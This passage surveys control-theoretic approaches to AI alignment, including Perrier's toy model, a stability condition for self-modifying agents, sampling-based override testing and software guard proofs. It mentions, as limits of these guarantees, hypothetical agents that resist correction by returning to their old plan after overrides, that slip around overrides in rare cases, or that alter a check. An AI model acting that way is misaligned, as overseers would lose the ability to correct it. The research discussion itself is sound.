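Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues on this basis that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Tests of individual models often fail to generalise, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Critics object that large models have billions of weights and are highly nonlinear. Perrier replies that control theory includes methods for uncertain and noisy systems, and that even an approximate mathematical description of a system can give useful safety bounds.

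Perrier's worked case is much simpler than a real AI model. It describes training and a safety score with two equations:

- w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)
- y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of weights, u is the training update and y is the safety score. The terms ξ and v are random noise, and c is a known list of how much each weight contributes to the score. Control theory has standard formulas for the best controller and the best estimator in a system of this form.

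Nobody has such a list c for a large language model, whose behaviour is not a weighted sum of its weights. The toy model also has a problem, because an estimator that receives only the score gradually loses track of the individual weights. With two weights and a score of w₁ + w₂, for example, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the score unchanged, and noise keeps producing changes like this. Perrier presents the case as an illustration and lists tractable but faithful models of AI agents as future research, so the premise is still an aim of the programme.

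Eslami and Yu prove more. They study an AI system that can adjust a controller's settings, switch between controllers, call tools, rearrange its own workflow and revise its goal. Each of these freedoms uses up part of the loop's tendency to settle. Leaving out the workflow, their condition for stability is

- γ > a + g + β·τ + ln(ν)/T

On the left, γ is the rate at which the loop settles if the agent changes nothing. The terms on the right are reductions in that rate: a from adjusting settings, g from revising the goal, and β·τ from a total delay τ. The last term is the reduction from switching. One switch can multiply an energy-like measure of the system's distance from rest by at most ν, and T is the average time between switches.

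Suppose γ is 1, a and g are 0.2 each, the delay adds 0.3, and a switch can double the energy. With a switch every 5 seconds, the right-hand side is 0.84, which is less than γ, so the loop is certain to settle. With a switch every 2 seconds, the right-hand side is 1.05 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the loop might still be stable. An agent that reasons for longer before it acts increases τ, so it has to switch less often for the guarantee to hold.

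In one simulation without delay or adaptation, the theory required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became stable at about 1.2 seconds. These figures agree well, but the system had only two state variables and its equations were known exactly. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their assumptions may be difficult to check for a language model.

Even under those assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the system settles, not that it settles where a person wants. An agent that smoothly returned to its old plan after every override could meet the stability condition without accepting correction.

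Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe a method that doesn't need equations for the model. A tester divides the possible outcomes into Q groups and runs many trials with different interventions. To find every group that a trial reaches with a probability of at least ε, with an overall chance of failure of δ, it is enough to run

- J ≥ max(Q, log(δ/Q)/log(1 − ε))

trials. With 20 groups, a 5% chance of failure and ε at 5%, the tester needs 117 trials. To find outcomes that occur once in 10,000 trials, the number rises to about 60,000. The guarantee is useful because it works for any model, but it covers only the kinds of intervention that the tester samples. A rare way around an override could be missing from the trials altogether.

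*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also describes research on the two subjects as fragmented and without a unified framework. It treats training from human feedback as a control loop in which the learning algorithm is the controller and the model is the system it controls. An agent that winds up would have to be the controller, so results about that loop don't transfer directly.

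*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing business agents, lists anti-windup among control theory's practical tools but says that control theory has only recently been applied to language-model agents. It adds that existing work treats agents one at a time and does not explain what happens when they interact. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who call their own framework "far from being a finished theory", acknowledge a similar gap in work on the controllers inside a single model. Researchers have designed and tested each controller separately, although in use a correction at one level changes the conditions for the others.

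Proof is more practical for the software around the model. The proof for LEANGUARD was possible because the program has exact rules, and the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. But it doesn't cover an agent that can change the check or find another route to the same action.
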